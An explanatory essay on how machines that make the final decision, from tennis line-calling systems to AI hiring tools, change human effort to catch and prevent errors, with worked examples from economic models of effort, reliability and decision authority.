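# How machines that make the final decision change human effort to catch, fix and prevent errors

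## What does it mean for a machine to make the final decision, and what is left for people to do?

Automation hands all or part of a task to a machine, such as a controller that keeps a chemical process steady, a set of cameras that judges where a tennis ball landed, or a language model that sorts job applications. People nearly always keep working on the task too. An operator is a person who works before, beside or after the machine, whether preparing what it acts on, watching it run, or fixing what it gets wrong. How much effort the operator puts into avoiding errors depends partly on how good the machine is and partly on who has the final say, which is the right to decide what happens when the operator and the machine disagree.

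*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation and describes two standard ways of classifying it. The first is by whether the machine presents information, analyses it, chooses a decision or carries out a physical action. The second is a scale from no automation to full automation. Moving up the scale reduces the operator's workload but raises the risk that the operator misses a failure. The scale measures how much a machine does, but a machine that does very little can still make the final decision. A tennis review system, for example, rules on only a handful of balls in a match, but each of its rulings overrides everyone else's.

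### One line call, four arrangements

Tennis is a convenient case because the question is always whether the ball landed in or out. According to *Line Calling* (2021), a short history by the International Tennis Federation, electronic help arrived in 1980, when Wimbledon introduced a device called Cyclops to assist officials. Cyclops sent infrared beams across the court and sounded a signal when a serve landed long. In the simplest version of this arrangement, the machine advises and the official makes the final decision after weighing the signal against what they saw.

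Suppose instead that the machine's signal counts as the call unless an official overrides it. The official still has the final say, but the machine's call now stands if the official isn't paying attention. Tennis has long had this kind of rule between two people. Under ITF's *Rules of Tennis* (2026), the chair umpire, who runs the match, may reverse a line umpire's call only when sure it was a clear mistake. The federation's manual for officials, ITF (2025), adds that to reverse a "good" call, the chair umpire must have seen a gap between the ball and the line, and must speak up almost at once. If a machine replaced the line umpire under the same rule, the chair umpire could correct glaring errors but not errors on close calls.

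Since 2006, professional tennis has let a machine overrule officials. Officials make the first call without seeing the result from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path. If a player challenges the call, Hawk-Eye's result becomes the chair umpire's final decision, with no appeal. Current rules allow each player up to three unsuccessful challenges a set. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) places this kind of review between advice and full automation. The official's call still stands when nobody challenges it or when Hawk-Eye cannot produce a result, so those decisions still depend on human care.

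Since 2025, a machine alone has made the line calls on every match court at Wimbledon, replacing the line judges the tournament had used for 147 years. Wimbledon's *The precision operation* (2025) describes twelve cameras around each court and a recorded voice that calls "Out!" within a tenth of a second. Aryna Sabalenka told reporters she found this easier because she no longer had to wonder whether to challenge. No official makes a first call, so if the system breaks down, there is no human call to use and play must stop. The supervisor can then wait, move the match, bring in line umpires or have the chair umpire call every line.

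People can also have the right to decide and not use it. In July 2025, someone mistakenly switched off Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system for three points. Fendrich (2025) reported in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* that the chair umpire could have ruled on a long ball himself, but he ordered a replay instead. The player who was disadvantaged thought the umpire "probably was scared" to step in, as Rothenberg recorded in *Calling Out for Humanity in Tennis*.

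### The kinds of effort, and when someone pays for them

Getting line calls right takes several kinds of work, and their costs fall at different times.

| Effort | In line calling | When someone pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Care: getting one's own part right in the first place | A line umpire concentrates on the line | On every ball |
| Catching: noticing that an output is wrong | A player or a review official doubts a call | On every ball, right or wrong |
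| Correcting the output | The chair umpire awards or replays the point | Only after someone notices an error |
| Troubleshooting: finding out why the error happened | The vendor traces a missed call to its cause | Only after someone notices an error, though later balls benefit |
| Design effort: changing the system so that errors become rarer | The club removes a switch that staff can press by mistake | Once, for all future balls |

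Fixing consists of correcting and troubleshooting. In a 2025 Wimbledon quarter-final, the chair umpire corrected an error by having a point replayed after the system mistook one of Taylor Fritz's rally shots for a serve (Reuters, 2025).

Catching errors takes a lot of work because nobody knows beforehand which output is wrong, so the person watching has to check all of them. The approval standard for these systems, the Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), allows a live system of the top grade, gold, one missed or incorrect call per 12 hours of operation, and a live system of the lowest grade, bronze, one per 4 hours. If both run exactly at their limits, the gold system produces two thirds fewer errors to fix, but a person has to watch it for 12 hours to catch each one, rather than 4. A better machine therefore reduces the total work of fixing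 errors but not the work of watching for them, unless somebody decides to watch less.

Wimbledon no longer uses line judges, but its line-calling system still requires many people. A team of 50 operators works in a room with 144 screens. One operator covers two courts, working two hours on and one hour off. Every court also has a review official, in contact with the chair umpire, who monitors the system, reports malfunctions and can stop a rally when a late "out" is discovered. Installing and testing the system took nearly six weeks for a two-week tournament. The approval standard also requires troubleshooting and design work from vendors. If a system shows a problem during evaluation, its vendor must identify the root cause and supply evidence that the remedy worked and will prevent a recurrence.

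The people who do this later work are often not the ones who used to take care. In the business processes that Vu and colleagues describe, participants carry out the tasks, a manager monitors performance and commissions changes, and software developers build them. If work moves from care to design, it may move to people on a different payroll, and a study that observes only the operators would record this as a fall in effort.

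### What care is worth beside a machine

Reliability is the probability that the machine gets a case right on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a match produces 300 bounces an hour. One error in 12 hours is then one in 3,600 bounces, a reliability of about 99.97%. An average like this hides how the machine performs on hard cases. For a system of the middle grade, silver, the standard requires 95% correct decisions on balls that land between 25 and 100 mm from the edge of the line, but only 80% on closer balls, which are the ones players argue about.

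Economists call human effort and machine reliability substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other. If an attentive line umpire calls 90 of 100 close balls correctly and an inattentive one calls 70, attention prevents 20 errors. If a machine then corrects nine in ten of the umpire's errors, one error remains when the umpire is attentive and three when the umpire is not, so attention prevents only two. The machine here is a backstop, a second party that can rescue the outcome when the first party fails.

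Human effort and machine reliability are complements if more of one raises the value of the other. This happens when both have to succeed. Suppose a technician sets up the cameras before play, and a call is right only if the set-up is sound and the machine reads the ball correctly. Careful work raises the chance of a sound set-up from 80% to 100%. That care adds 10 correct calls per hundred if the machine reads half the balls correctly, and 19 if it reads 95% correctly.

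Moral hazard is the problem that people cut effort nobody observes when its benefit goes to someone else. In the line umpire example, concentrating through 100 close balls might cost the umpire £50 in fatigue, while each error that stands costs the players and the tournament £10. If a machine repairs half of all errors, concentrating prevents ten that would have stood. That saves £100, a net gain of £50 for everyone together. But the umpire, on a fixed fee, bears the £50 and receives none of the £100, so may not concentrate if nobody can tell the difference.

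If the machine instead repairs nine errors in ten, concentration is worth £20 and still costs £50, so the tournament should want the umpire to relax. A drop in care is a loss only when the lost care was worth more than it cost, and observing the drop doesn't tell us whether it was. The calculation also overstates the machine's benefit, because it assumes that a repaired error does no harm. Almog and colleagues point out that a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and reversing the call can't resume it. The chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

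### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the worry that automation leaves people with a worse job, and one they will do badly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She criticized designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them from the system.

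Bainbridge found two ironies in that attitude. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. She could not give figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret. The second is that the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support. In slides published by USENIX, an association for computer-systems specialists, a speaker made a claim that Bainbridge did not, that automation shifts some errors from operators to designers, and added that design errors are harder to detect, tolerate and fix.

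Her operator still has two duties, which are to monitor the automatic system and to take over or call for help when it goes wrong. She cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

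The operator has to check the work of a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the machine processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The operator may not know enough to do that either, if the job was automated because human judgement was not good enough.

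Taking over is no easier. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no such preparation and must act on minimal information, using skills that fade without practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

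Bainbridge's argument is limited in two ways. Her operator can override the machine, and is there to do so. She touched on computers that guard against human error, but she did not focus on people whose decisions a machine can reverse. She also wrote mainly about what people are able to do, whereas an economist would ask what they choose to do, given how much effort it takes and who benefits. Better pay could change that choice, but it would not extend the half hour for which people can keep close watch.

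### Two expectations

The simplest expectation is that people take less care when a machine makes the final decision, because their care changes fewer outcomes and it makes sense to save the effort or use it elsewhere. Consistent with this, Bainbridge cited a 1972 observation that the operator seemed willing to let the computer take most of the responsibility under light loads. But the same observer found that operators overrode the computer much more often when loads were heavy. Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

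A machine with the final say may instead make people work harder, or at different things. Almog and colleagues consider both possibilities in the case of review. Officials may feel less need to be careful because their mistakes can be corrected, or more need because the public can see them. An official whose mistake appears on a stadium screen has a reason to concentrate that officials in 2005 did not have. Review may also make one kind of mistake more embarrassing than another, and people may then make fewer of the first kind and more of the second without trying any harder overall. Almog and colleagues' study of tennis officials found such a shift and no evidence that initial calls became less accurate.

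Bainbridge reported a study of pilots flying with an autopilot. They planned in less depth when abnormal conditions arose outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think. Measuring how closely the pilots watched their controls would have missed this extra planning. A test of the first expectation can look at the errors people make before the machine steps in, but testing whether effort has moved requires counting the hours spent on set-up, troubleshooting and redesign, including those of people who never do the original task.

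## When does a more reliable machine make human care worth less, and when worth more?

In the tennis examples, a backstop made the umpire's attention worth less and a more reliable machine made the technician's worth more, but each example compared only two fixed levels of attention. Economists usually assume that people choose how much effort to make by weighing what it achieves against how burdensome it is. A better machine then changes how hard people work, which can undo part of the improvement or add to it.

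### Two basic cases

A made-up example shows both effects. Let r be the machine's reliability and e the operator's effort, measured as the probability that the operator does their own part correctly. A correct outcome adds 1 to the total payoff, and effort subtracts e²/2, so each extra bit of effort subtracts more than the last. For now, the operator bears the whole burden of the effort and receives the whole benefit, which leaves out moral hazard.

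In the first case the machine is a backstop, and the outcome is wrong only if the machine and the operator both fail. If their failures are independent, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − e). This assumes that the right answer is chosen whenever either of them has it, which in practice depends on who has the final say. More effort raises the probability of success at the rate 1 − r, because effort matters only when the machine is wrong, and raises the cost at the rate e. The operator does best where the two rates are equal, at e = 1 − r.

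In the second case, the machine carries out what the operator has prepared, so both have to succeed and the probability of success is r × e. Extra effort raises this probability at the rate r, because good preparation helps only when the machine works. The best level of effort is e = r.

| | Machine is right 50% of the time | Machine is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop: best effort | 0.5 | 0.1 |
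| Backstop: errors per 100 cases | 25 | 9 |
| Backstop: errors if effort stays at 0.5 | 25 | 5 |
| Preparation: best effort | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Preparation: failures per 100 cases | 75 | 19 |
| Preparation: failures if effort stays at 0.5 | 75 | 55 |

When the machine serves as a backstop, the better machine would remove 20 errors per hundred cases if the operator kept working as hard as before, but the operator eases off, so it removes only 16. When the operator's work is preparation for the machine's, the operator works harder, and failures fall much further than the better machine alone could have reduced them.

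The operator in the backstop case is right to reduce effort. Keeping effort at 0.5 would prevent four more errors per hundred cases, worth 0.04 per case, but the extra effort would cost 0.12 per case. If the operator received only half the benefit of a correct outcome, effort would halve in both cases, but it would still fall with reliability in the backstop case and rise with reliability in the other.

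Adding a weak machine can even increase errors. When the operator chooses the best level of effort, the error rate in this example is r(1 − r), which rises until the machine is right half the time and then falls. But if effort costs e² instead of e²/2, the error rate always falls as the machine improves. In examples of this form, a weak machine adds errors only if the operator alone would have got more than half the cases right.

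### When every step has to succeed

The preparation case is a two-step version of a formula from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Michael Kremer, an economist, considered a product that takes n tasks to make. Each worker has a skill q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is

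k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where k is capital, α measures how much capital adds to output, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake.

Because the skills multiply, a worker's skill is worth more when everyone else's is higher. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and one worker improves from preserving 90% of the product's value to preserving all of it. If the other nine tasks each preserve 80%, the improvement adds about 1.3% of the product's full value. If they each preserve 99%, it adds about 9.1%. Replacing nine 80% workers with 99% machines would therefore make the last worker's mistakes destroy about seven times as much value.

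Kremer also considered production in stages, where a mistake destroys all the work done so far, so the most skilled workers belong at the later stages. He gave the example of Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. If a part is worth £10 when it enters the final stage and £100 when it leaves, cutting the mistake rate by one percentage point is worth £1 per part in the final stage, but only 10p in the stage before.

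In Kremer's model, workers do not choose how hard to work, so applying his formula to effort extends it. The closest he comes is letting people choose how much education to get. When firms cannot observe skill perfectly, people have more reason to invest in skill if others do too. Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, but a backstop is an exception because it gives the same task a second try. A machine is therefore likely to raise the value of care if it does a different task from the operator's, and to lower it if it repeats or corrects the operator's work.

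Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest, which they call the "focus" mechanism. For example, suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task is the number of hours spent on it divided by four. Two hours on each gives a quality of 0.5 per task and 0.06 overall. If a machine takes over one task and does it worse than the worker did, at 0.4, the worker can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the others, and overall quality nearly doubles, to 0.12.

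Automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together, even if machines improve gradually. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. However, their model fixes a worker's total time, so it shows how workers divide their effort among tasks but not whether they would choose to work less.

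### A threshold at which effort stops

Effort falls smoothly in the backstop example because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing and is always worth making. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) assume instead in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that every unit of effort costs the same amount, γ, so effort can drop to zero all at once.

In this model, a worker uses an AI tool to produce something. Output rises, with diminishing returns, with the sum of the worker's effort and a contribution that depends on the worker's skill and the tool's help. If the tool always works, the worker adds effort until one more unit is no longer worth γ. A more helpful tool replaces some of that effort, leaving output the same. Once the contribution from skill and the tool exceeds the total at which the worker would stop, effort is zero and output rises. A fully reliable tool therefore never reduces output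 in this model, as long as skill stays the same.

An unreliable tool can. Suppose it works with probability q and otherwise contributes nothing, and the worker has to decide on effort before finding out which. In the simplest version, each unit of input adds β to output until the job is complete. If a working tool can complete the job alone, effort matters only when the tool fails, so a unit of effort is worth β(1 − q). The worker makes the effort if that is at least γ, which means

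q ≤ (β − γ)/β.

For example, an unskilled worker with β = 1 and γ = 0.3 has a threshold of 0.7. If the tool works 70% of the time, the worker does the whole job as if the tool weren't there, and every job is completed. If it works 71% of the time, the worker does nothing, and only 71% of jobs are completed. Output then rises as the tool improves but returns to its old level only when the tool never fails.

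The worker is slightly better off just past the threshold, since the lost output is worth 0.29 per job and the saved effort 0.30. A client who receives the output but makes none of the effort loses 29% of the output. This version of the model is simplified. Workers who differ in how burdensome they find the effort would stop at different levels of reliability, so their total effort would fall more gradually.

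A tool can also improve by helping more when it works, while failing just as often. Aouad and colleagues prove that this improvement lowers output, at least at first, if the value of extra input falls at a proportional rate that rises with input. For an output function p(x), this rate is −p″(x)/p′(x), which economists call absolute risk aversion. If the rate falls as input rises, a more helpful tool always raises output.

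Suppose a job of the first kind needs an unknown amount of work, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and any work beyond that amount is wasted. If the worker and any tool together put in x, expected output is x − x²/2. Suppose also that a unit of effort is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.4 to expected output. A worker without a tool then puts in 0.6 and produces 0.42 on average. With a tool that contributes 0.6 half the time and nothing otherwise, the worker cuts effort by the tool's average contribution, to 0.3. Total input still averages 0.6, but it is 0.9 when the tool works, which produces 0.495, and 0.3 when it fails, which produces 0.255. Average output falls to 0.375 because the gain when the tool works is smaller than the loss when it fails.

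The fall in output disappears if the worker can judge the tool's work before deciding how much effort to make. Suppose a tool works 80% of the time, with β = 1 and γ = 0.3 again. A worker who can't tell good output from bad makes no effort, because there is only a 20% chance that it will be needed. A worker who can tell leaves the good output alone and does the work on the other 20% of jobs. The more skilled worker may therefore make more effort on average, although skill normally reduces the effort needed. The fall can still happen if the worker can judge the output only some of the time.

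### Misjudging the machine

These workers know how often the tool fails. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens when they don't. In their model a worker sets up a project, an AI system attempts it, and the worker spends t hours reviewing and correcting the result. The system succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−αs), where s is its scale, meaning the resources put into it, and α measures how well scale turns into success on this kind of task. The project fails only if the system and the reviewer both fail, so this is another backstop, and its probability of success is

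1 − exp(−αs − t).

The worker has a limited number of hours and wants as many successful projects as possible. Every hour spent on review therefore leaves less time to start other projects. The worker can tell the system's scale from its version or price, but may be wrong about α.

The table applies their formula to made-up numbers. The worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and the system's true success rate is 20%.

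| What the worker believes | Review per project (hours) | Projects attempted | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system available | 1.15 | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| The system never succeeds | 1.15 | 46.6 | 34.7 |
| The system succeeds 20% of the time (correct) | 0.81 | 55.2 | 35.6 |
| The system succeeds 50% of the time | 0 | 100 | 20.0 |

The worker who thinks the system is useless succeeds at about one fewer project than the worker who judges it correctly. The worker who overestimates it stops reviewing, attempts twice as many projects as someone with no system, and completes far fewer.

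Qi and Wang prove that when workers have correct beliefs about the system, making it larger never reduces the number of successes. If workers underestimate the system, a larger one still helps, but more slowly. If they overestimate α by enough, then over some range of sizes a larger system reduces the number of successes, and at some scales people would achieve more alone. Workers who overestimate α misjudge a large system more than a small one, because the error in α is multiplied by scale. The harm disappears once the system is so good that even a well-informed worker would not review its output.

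In the model, only successes count, and a failure does no harm beyond the time it took. This makes review look less valuable than it is in law or medicine, where someone may act on a wrong answer. When the worker has correct beliefs, the share of projects that fail rises from 32% without the system to 36% with it, because the worker gets more successes by rushing through more projects. A well-informed worker in this example would stop reviewing altogether once the system was right half the time.

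Qi and Wang give reasons why workers' wrong beliefs about a system can last even as they gain experience with it. The same system performs differently on different tasks, new versions arrive before people have learned about the old ones, and people often see whether the system was right only when they follow its advice. They cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is evidence that using a tool does not by itself correct a wrong belief about it.

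An employer who pays each time someone uses the system has another reason to want more review, because a worker who abandons a half-checked project to start another spends the employer's money. This conflict gets worse if the worker overestimates the system, but a worker who slightly underestimates it may review about as much as the employer wants.

### Replacing a colleague with a machine

A machine may also affect people's effort by replacing one of their coworkers. *Managing automation in teams* (Dogan and Yildirim, 2021) studies a firm that can replace one of two employees with a machine that always works hard. The employees can see each other's effort, but the firm has only an imperfect evaluation of each person's performance.

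The firm can use this by paying a bonus only when both employees perform well. If one slacks, the other has less reason to work and may slack in return, so each has something to lose by slacking first. An employee working beside a machine doesn't face that threat, so the firm has to pay more for the same effort.

In a made-up example, effort costs an employee £10 per period, and the chance of a good evaluation is 80% for someone who works and 40% for someone who slacks. An employee beside a machine needs a £25 bonus for a good evaluation, because the 40-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting it then just covers the £10 cost of effort. Expected pay is £20. Two employees who value next period's money at 90% of this period's will both work for a joint bonus of about £21.55 each, which they earn 64% of the time, so expected pay is £13.79 each. Replacing one of them with a machine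 saves £13.79 but adds £6.21 to the other's expected pay, so the machine is worth having only if it costs less than about £7.59 per period.

Replacing one of two employees with a machine also stops the firm from comparing their results. If a good market helps everyone's results, the firm can separate effort from luck by rewarding whichever employee does better, which it can't do with only one employee. Dogan and Yildirim find that automation is always worthwhile when the firm would have paid each employee on their own results anyway, because there is then no interaction between employees to lose.

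They also consider a machine that helps both employees and replaces neither. It reduces the cost of effort but makes good results more likely even for employees who slack, so good results are weaker evidence of effort. In the example above, if there were a 50% chance that everyone would get a good evaluation regardless of effort, the bonus for an employee paid on their own results would have to double to £50. The lower cost of effort may or may not offset this increase.

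In another version of the model, success requires both the employee's and the machine's effort, as in the preparation case. The firm runs the machine at full capacity, which makes the employee's effort as valuable as possible. But if success is worth 1 and effort e costs the employee e²/2, the firm earns the most by paying the employee half the value of a success, and the employee then makes only half the effort that would be best for the two of them together. A reliable machine can therefore make effort more valuable while the employee's share of that value is too small to bring out the best level of effort.

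### Replacing one link in a chain

When workers act one after another, a machine's effect on the others depends on its position in the chain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) consider a chain in which each worker sees whether the previous one did their part. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays bonuses when it does. Each worker works if the previous one did and slacks otherwise, so if the first worker slacks, everyone slacks and the project will probably fail. Because the first worker fears setting off this "domino effect", a small bonus is enough to keep them working.

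A machine does its part even if a worker earlier in the chain slacked off. The worker after the machine sees completed work and carries on as normal, so the slacking doesn't spread. Because slacking then does less damage, the manager has to pay the earlier worker more to prevent it.

Suppose a project has three workers. Effort costs each of them £10, and running the machine also costs £10. The project succeeds with probability 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% when zero, one, two or three parts are done properly. The smallest bonus that keeps someone working is £10 divided by how much the probability of success falls if that person slacks.

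| Worker replaced | First worker's bonus | Middle worker's bonus | Last worker's bonus | Manager's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £14.29 | £16.67 | £25.00 | £44.76 |
| First | – | £16.67 | £25.00 | £43.33 |
| Middle | £25.00 | – | £25.00 | £50.00 |
| Last | £16.67 | £25.00 | – | £43.33 |

If the first worker slacks, the chance of success falls from 80% to 10% without a machine, but only to 40% with a machine in the middle, because the machine and the last worker still do their work. If the manager left the first worker's bonus at £14.29, that worker would slack.

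Cheng and colleagues find that in a team of three, the manager should never replace the middle worker, who passes on whether the first one worked. The manager does best to replace the first or last worker at random, choosing the last at least as often as the first, and not to tell the team when a machine is in use. The manager can also benefit from leaving the machine idle some of the time.

The machine in this model is no more reliable than the person it replaces, because everyone works when the bonuses are right. The first worker has less reason to work because the machine does not react to slacking. Cheng and colleagues find that a manager would prefer a machine that could also slack. A chain can therefore have both effects. Each person's care is worth more when the other steps succeed, but a step that succeeds regardless gives someone else less to lose by being careless.

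These models assume that workers calculate the consequences of slacking and respond to them. *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation* reports an experiment in which people shared a project with a coworker or a robot that did the task before or after theirs. Automation raised the share of projects completed and shortened the time they took. But people working with a robot took longer over their own tasks, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. Participants also often took longer than the theory prescribed or failed to finish, so even a correct account of what their effort was worth would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

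## Does moving the final say from a person to a machine reduce effort?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who gives the final say to either a person or a machine, and examines how hard the person then tries. Unlike in the earlier models, the result depends on who prevails when the two disagree. In this model, moving the final say to the machine never increases the person's effort and usually reduces it, so an employer may want to leave a person in charge even when the machine would choose better.

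### The original model of a boss and a subordinate

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. A boss who knows nothing about the options approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would be worse, so the subordinate has the real authority. A boss who has studied the options picks their own favourite, and the subordinate's work may go to waste. The more the boss investigates, the less reason the subordinate has to investigate. Giving the subordinate the right to decide encourages initiative but reduces the boss's control.

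In that model, both people choose how hard to investigate. Athey and colleagues replace the boss's investigation with a machine that costs nothing to run and succeeds with a fixed probability that everyone knows.

### How the final say affects effort

Suppose a firm is filling a job. The best applicant for the firm is worth B to the firm and βb to the hiring manager. Another applicant, the manager's favourite, is worth b to the manager and αB to the firm. α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how much each side likes the other's favourite. Some other applicants are so bad that neither side would choose at random, and leaving the job empty is worth 0 to both.

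The employer first decides whether the manager or the machine gets the final say. The manager then chooses an effort e, the probability of finding out which applicant is which, at a cost g(e). The machine finds this out with probability E, its reliability. Whichever lacks the final say reports its findings in a form the other can verify, and the other then makes the choice.

| Who has identified the applicants | Probability | Hired if the manager decides | Hired if the machine decides |
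|---|---|---|---|
| Both | eE | Manager's favourite | Firm's favourite |
| Only the manager | e(1 − E) | Manager's favourite | Manager's favourite |
| Only the machine | (1 − e)E | Firm's favourite | Firm's favourite |
| Neither | (1 − e)(1 − E) | Nobody | Nobody |

The final say matters only when both have identified the applicants. Adding up the cases gives each side's expected payoff:

| | Manager decides | Machine decides |
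|---|---|---|
| Employer's payoff | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
| Manager's payoff | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

The manager adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. Writing g′(e) for the cost of a little more effort, the manager's choice satisfies

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) if the manager decides, and

(1 − E)b = g′(e) if the machine decides.

The left side of the first condition exceeds that of the second by E(1 − β)b, which is zero or more because β is at most 1. Extra effort is more burdensome the harder the manager already works, so effort is never higher when the machine decides. The difference comes from cases where the machine has already identified the applicants. A manager with the final say can still gain by identifying them too, because the manager can then hire someone worth b instead of βb, whereas a manager without it gains nothing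 because the machine hires the firm's favourite anyway.

With g(e) = e²/2 and b = B = 1, a manager with no machine makes an effort of 1. Suppose the manager gets a machine with E = 0.6, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. If the machine only advises, effort falls to 0.7, because the manager can rely on its suggestion. If it also gets the final say, effort falls to 0.4. In this example, half the total fall comes from the machine's advice alone. Consistent with this effect of advice, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

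If β = 1, the manager likes the firm's favourite as much as their own, and moving the final say does not change effort. Umpires and tournament organisers both want correct line calls, so this model predicts that an umpire will take equal care whether a machine advises or overrules, unless the umpire minds being overruled.

### Who should decide

In the example, the employer's payoff is 0.740 if the manager decides and 0.728 if the machine does, so the manager should keep the final say. The machine would be the better choice if the manager's effort were the same either way. At an effort of 0.4, letting the manager decide would lower the employer's payoff from 0.728 to 0.680, because the manager sometimes hires a favourite when the machine has found someone better. But the manager makes more effort when given the final say, which adds 0.060 to the payoff and slightly outweighs that loss. The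 extra effort also halves the chance that the job stays empty, from 24% to 12%.

To find the general rule, call the two efforts e_person and e_machine, after who decides. Subtracting one of the employer's payoffs from the other shows that the machine should decide if

(1 − E)α × e_machine ≥ (α − E) × e_person.

If E is at least α, this always holds. The firm then gets more on average from the machine's search alone than from the manager's favourite, so no amount of effort justifies leaving the manager in charge. If E is below α, the condition becomes

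(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_person/e_machine.

In the example, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 1.75, so the manager should decide. With the same α and β, the machine should decide once E reaches two thirds.

Athey and colleagues' working paper also applies this rule to effort costs of the form g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1 + γ), where a higher γ makes effort respond less to rewards. Under the effort conditions, the right side of the rule should then be ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ), but the working paper prints the fraction upside down and gives the exponent as γ. At γ = 1, the printed version reduces to αβ ≤ 1, which is always true, so the machine would always get the final say. The example contradicts this.

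Correcting the formula also reverses one piece of advice. The working paper recommends giving the machine the final say as long as γ is not too high, but the employer should do so as long as γ is not too low. When γ is high, effort barely responds to rewards, so the employer loses little effort by putting the machine in charge. With γ = 2 in the example, the machine should decide, because the employer's payoff is then 0.802, compared with 0.767 if the person decides. The error does not affect the effort conditions or the conclusion, in the abstract that Athey and colleagues published in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, that an employer who wants effort is more likely to leave the person in charge.

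An employer can also divide the final say. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a boss lets the subordinate act and steps in only when the loss would be large, much as a tennis chair umpire may reverse only clear mistakes. More simply, the machine could win a random half of disagreements. The manager's effort would then be 0.55, and the employer's payoff would be 0.743, slightly higher than if the manager or the machine always had the final say.

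### Why an employer might want a worse machine

Suppose the machine has the final say and the manager's favourite is as good for the firm as anyone (α = 1). With b = B = 1 and the same cost of effort as before, the manager makes an effort of 1 − E, and the employer's payoff is

E + (1 − E)².

The payoff is 1 if the machine never works, 0.75 if it works half the time, and 1 if it always works. It dips in the middle because, as in the backstop example, the operator eases off faster than the machine improves.

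An employer in this position would do better to leave the final say with the manager. When α = 1, the manager's choice is just as good for the firm, and a manager with the final say works harder. With β = 0.5 and a machine that works half the time, leaving the final say with the manager raises the payoff from 0.75 to 0.875, which is still less than the payoff with no machine. With α = 0.8, the employer's payoff without a machine is 0.8, and giving a machine the final say raises it only if the machine works more than 75% of the time.

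The employer might also choose a biased machine, one that sometimes recommends someone other than the firm's favourite. Athey and colleagues find that this bias has no effect on the manager's effort if the machine has the final say, because effort then matters only when the machine has found nobody. If the manager has the final say and dislikes the machine's recommendations, the manager works harder to avoid having to accept them.

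The table compares four arrangements for managers who differ in how much they care about hiring their favourite. It keeps E = 0.6, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, except that the biased machine always recommends someone worth 0.8 to the firm and nothing to the manager.

| Employer's payoff | b = 1 | b = 0.85 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.400 |
| Manager decides, unbiased machine | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.670 |
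| Machine decides, unbiased machine | 0.728 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| Manager decides, biased machine | 0.800 | 0.752 | 0.640 |

When b = 1, the manager alone never fails, so the machine can only do harm. Athey and colleagues rule out this case in their general model by assuming that the last bit of effort is infinitely burdensome. When b = 0.85, the biased machine is best because it helps the firm when the manager fails, but the manager gains nothing from that help and so works as hard as if the machine weren't there. When b = 0.5, the manager fails so often that the quality of the machine's recommendations matters more than the effort they discourage.

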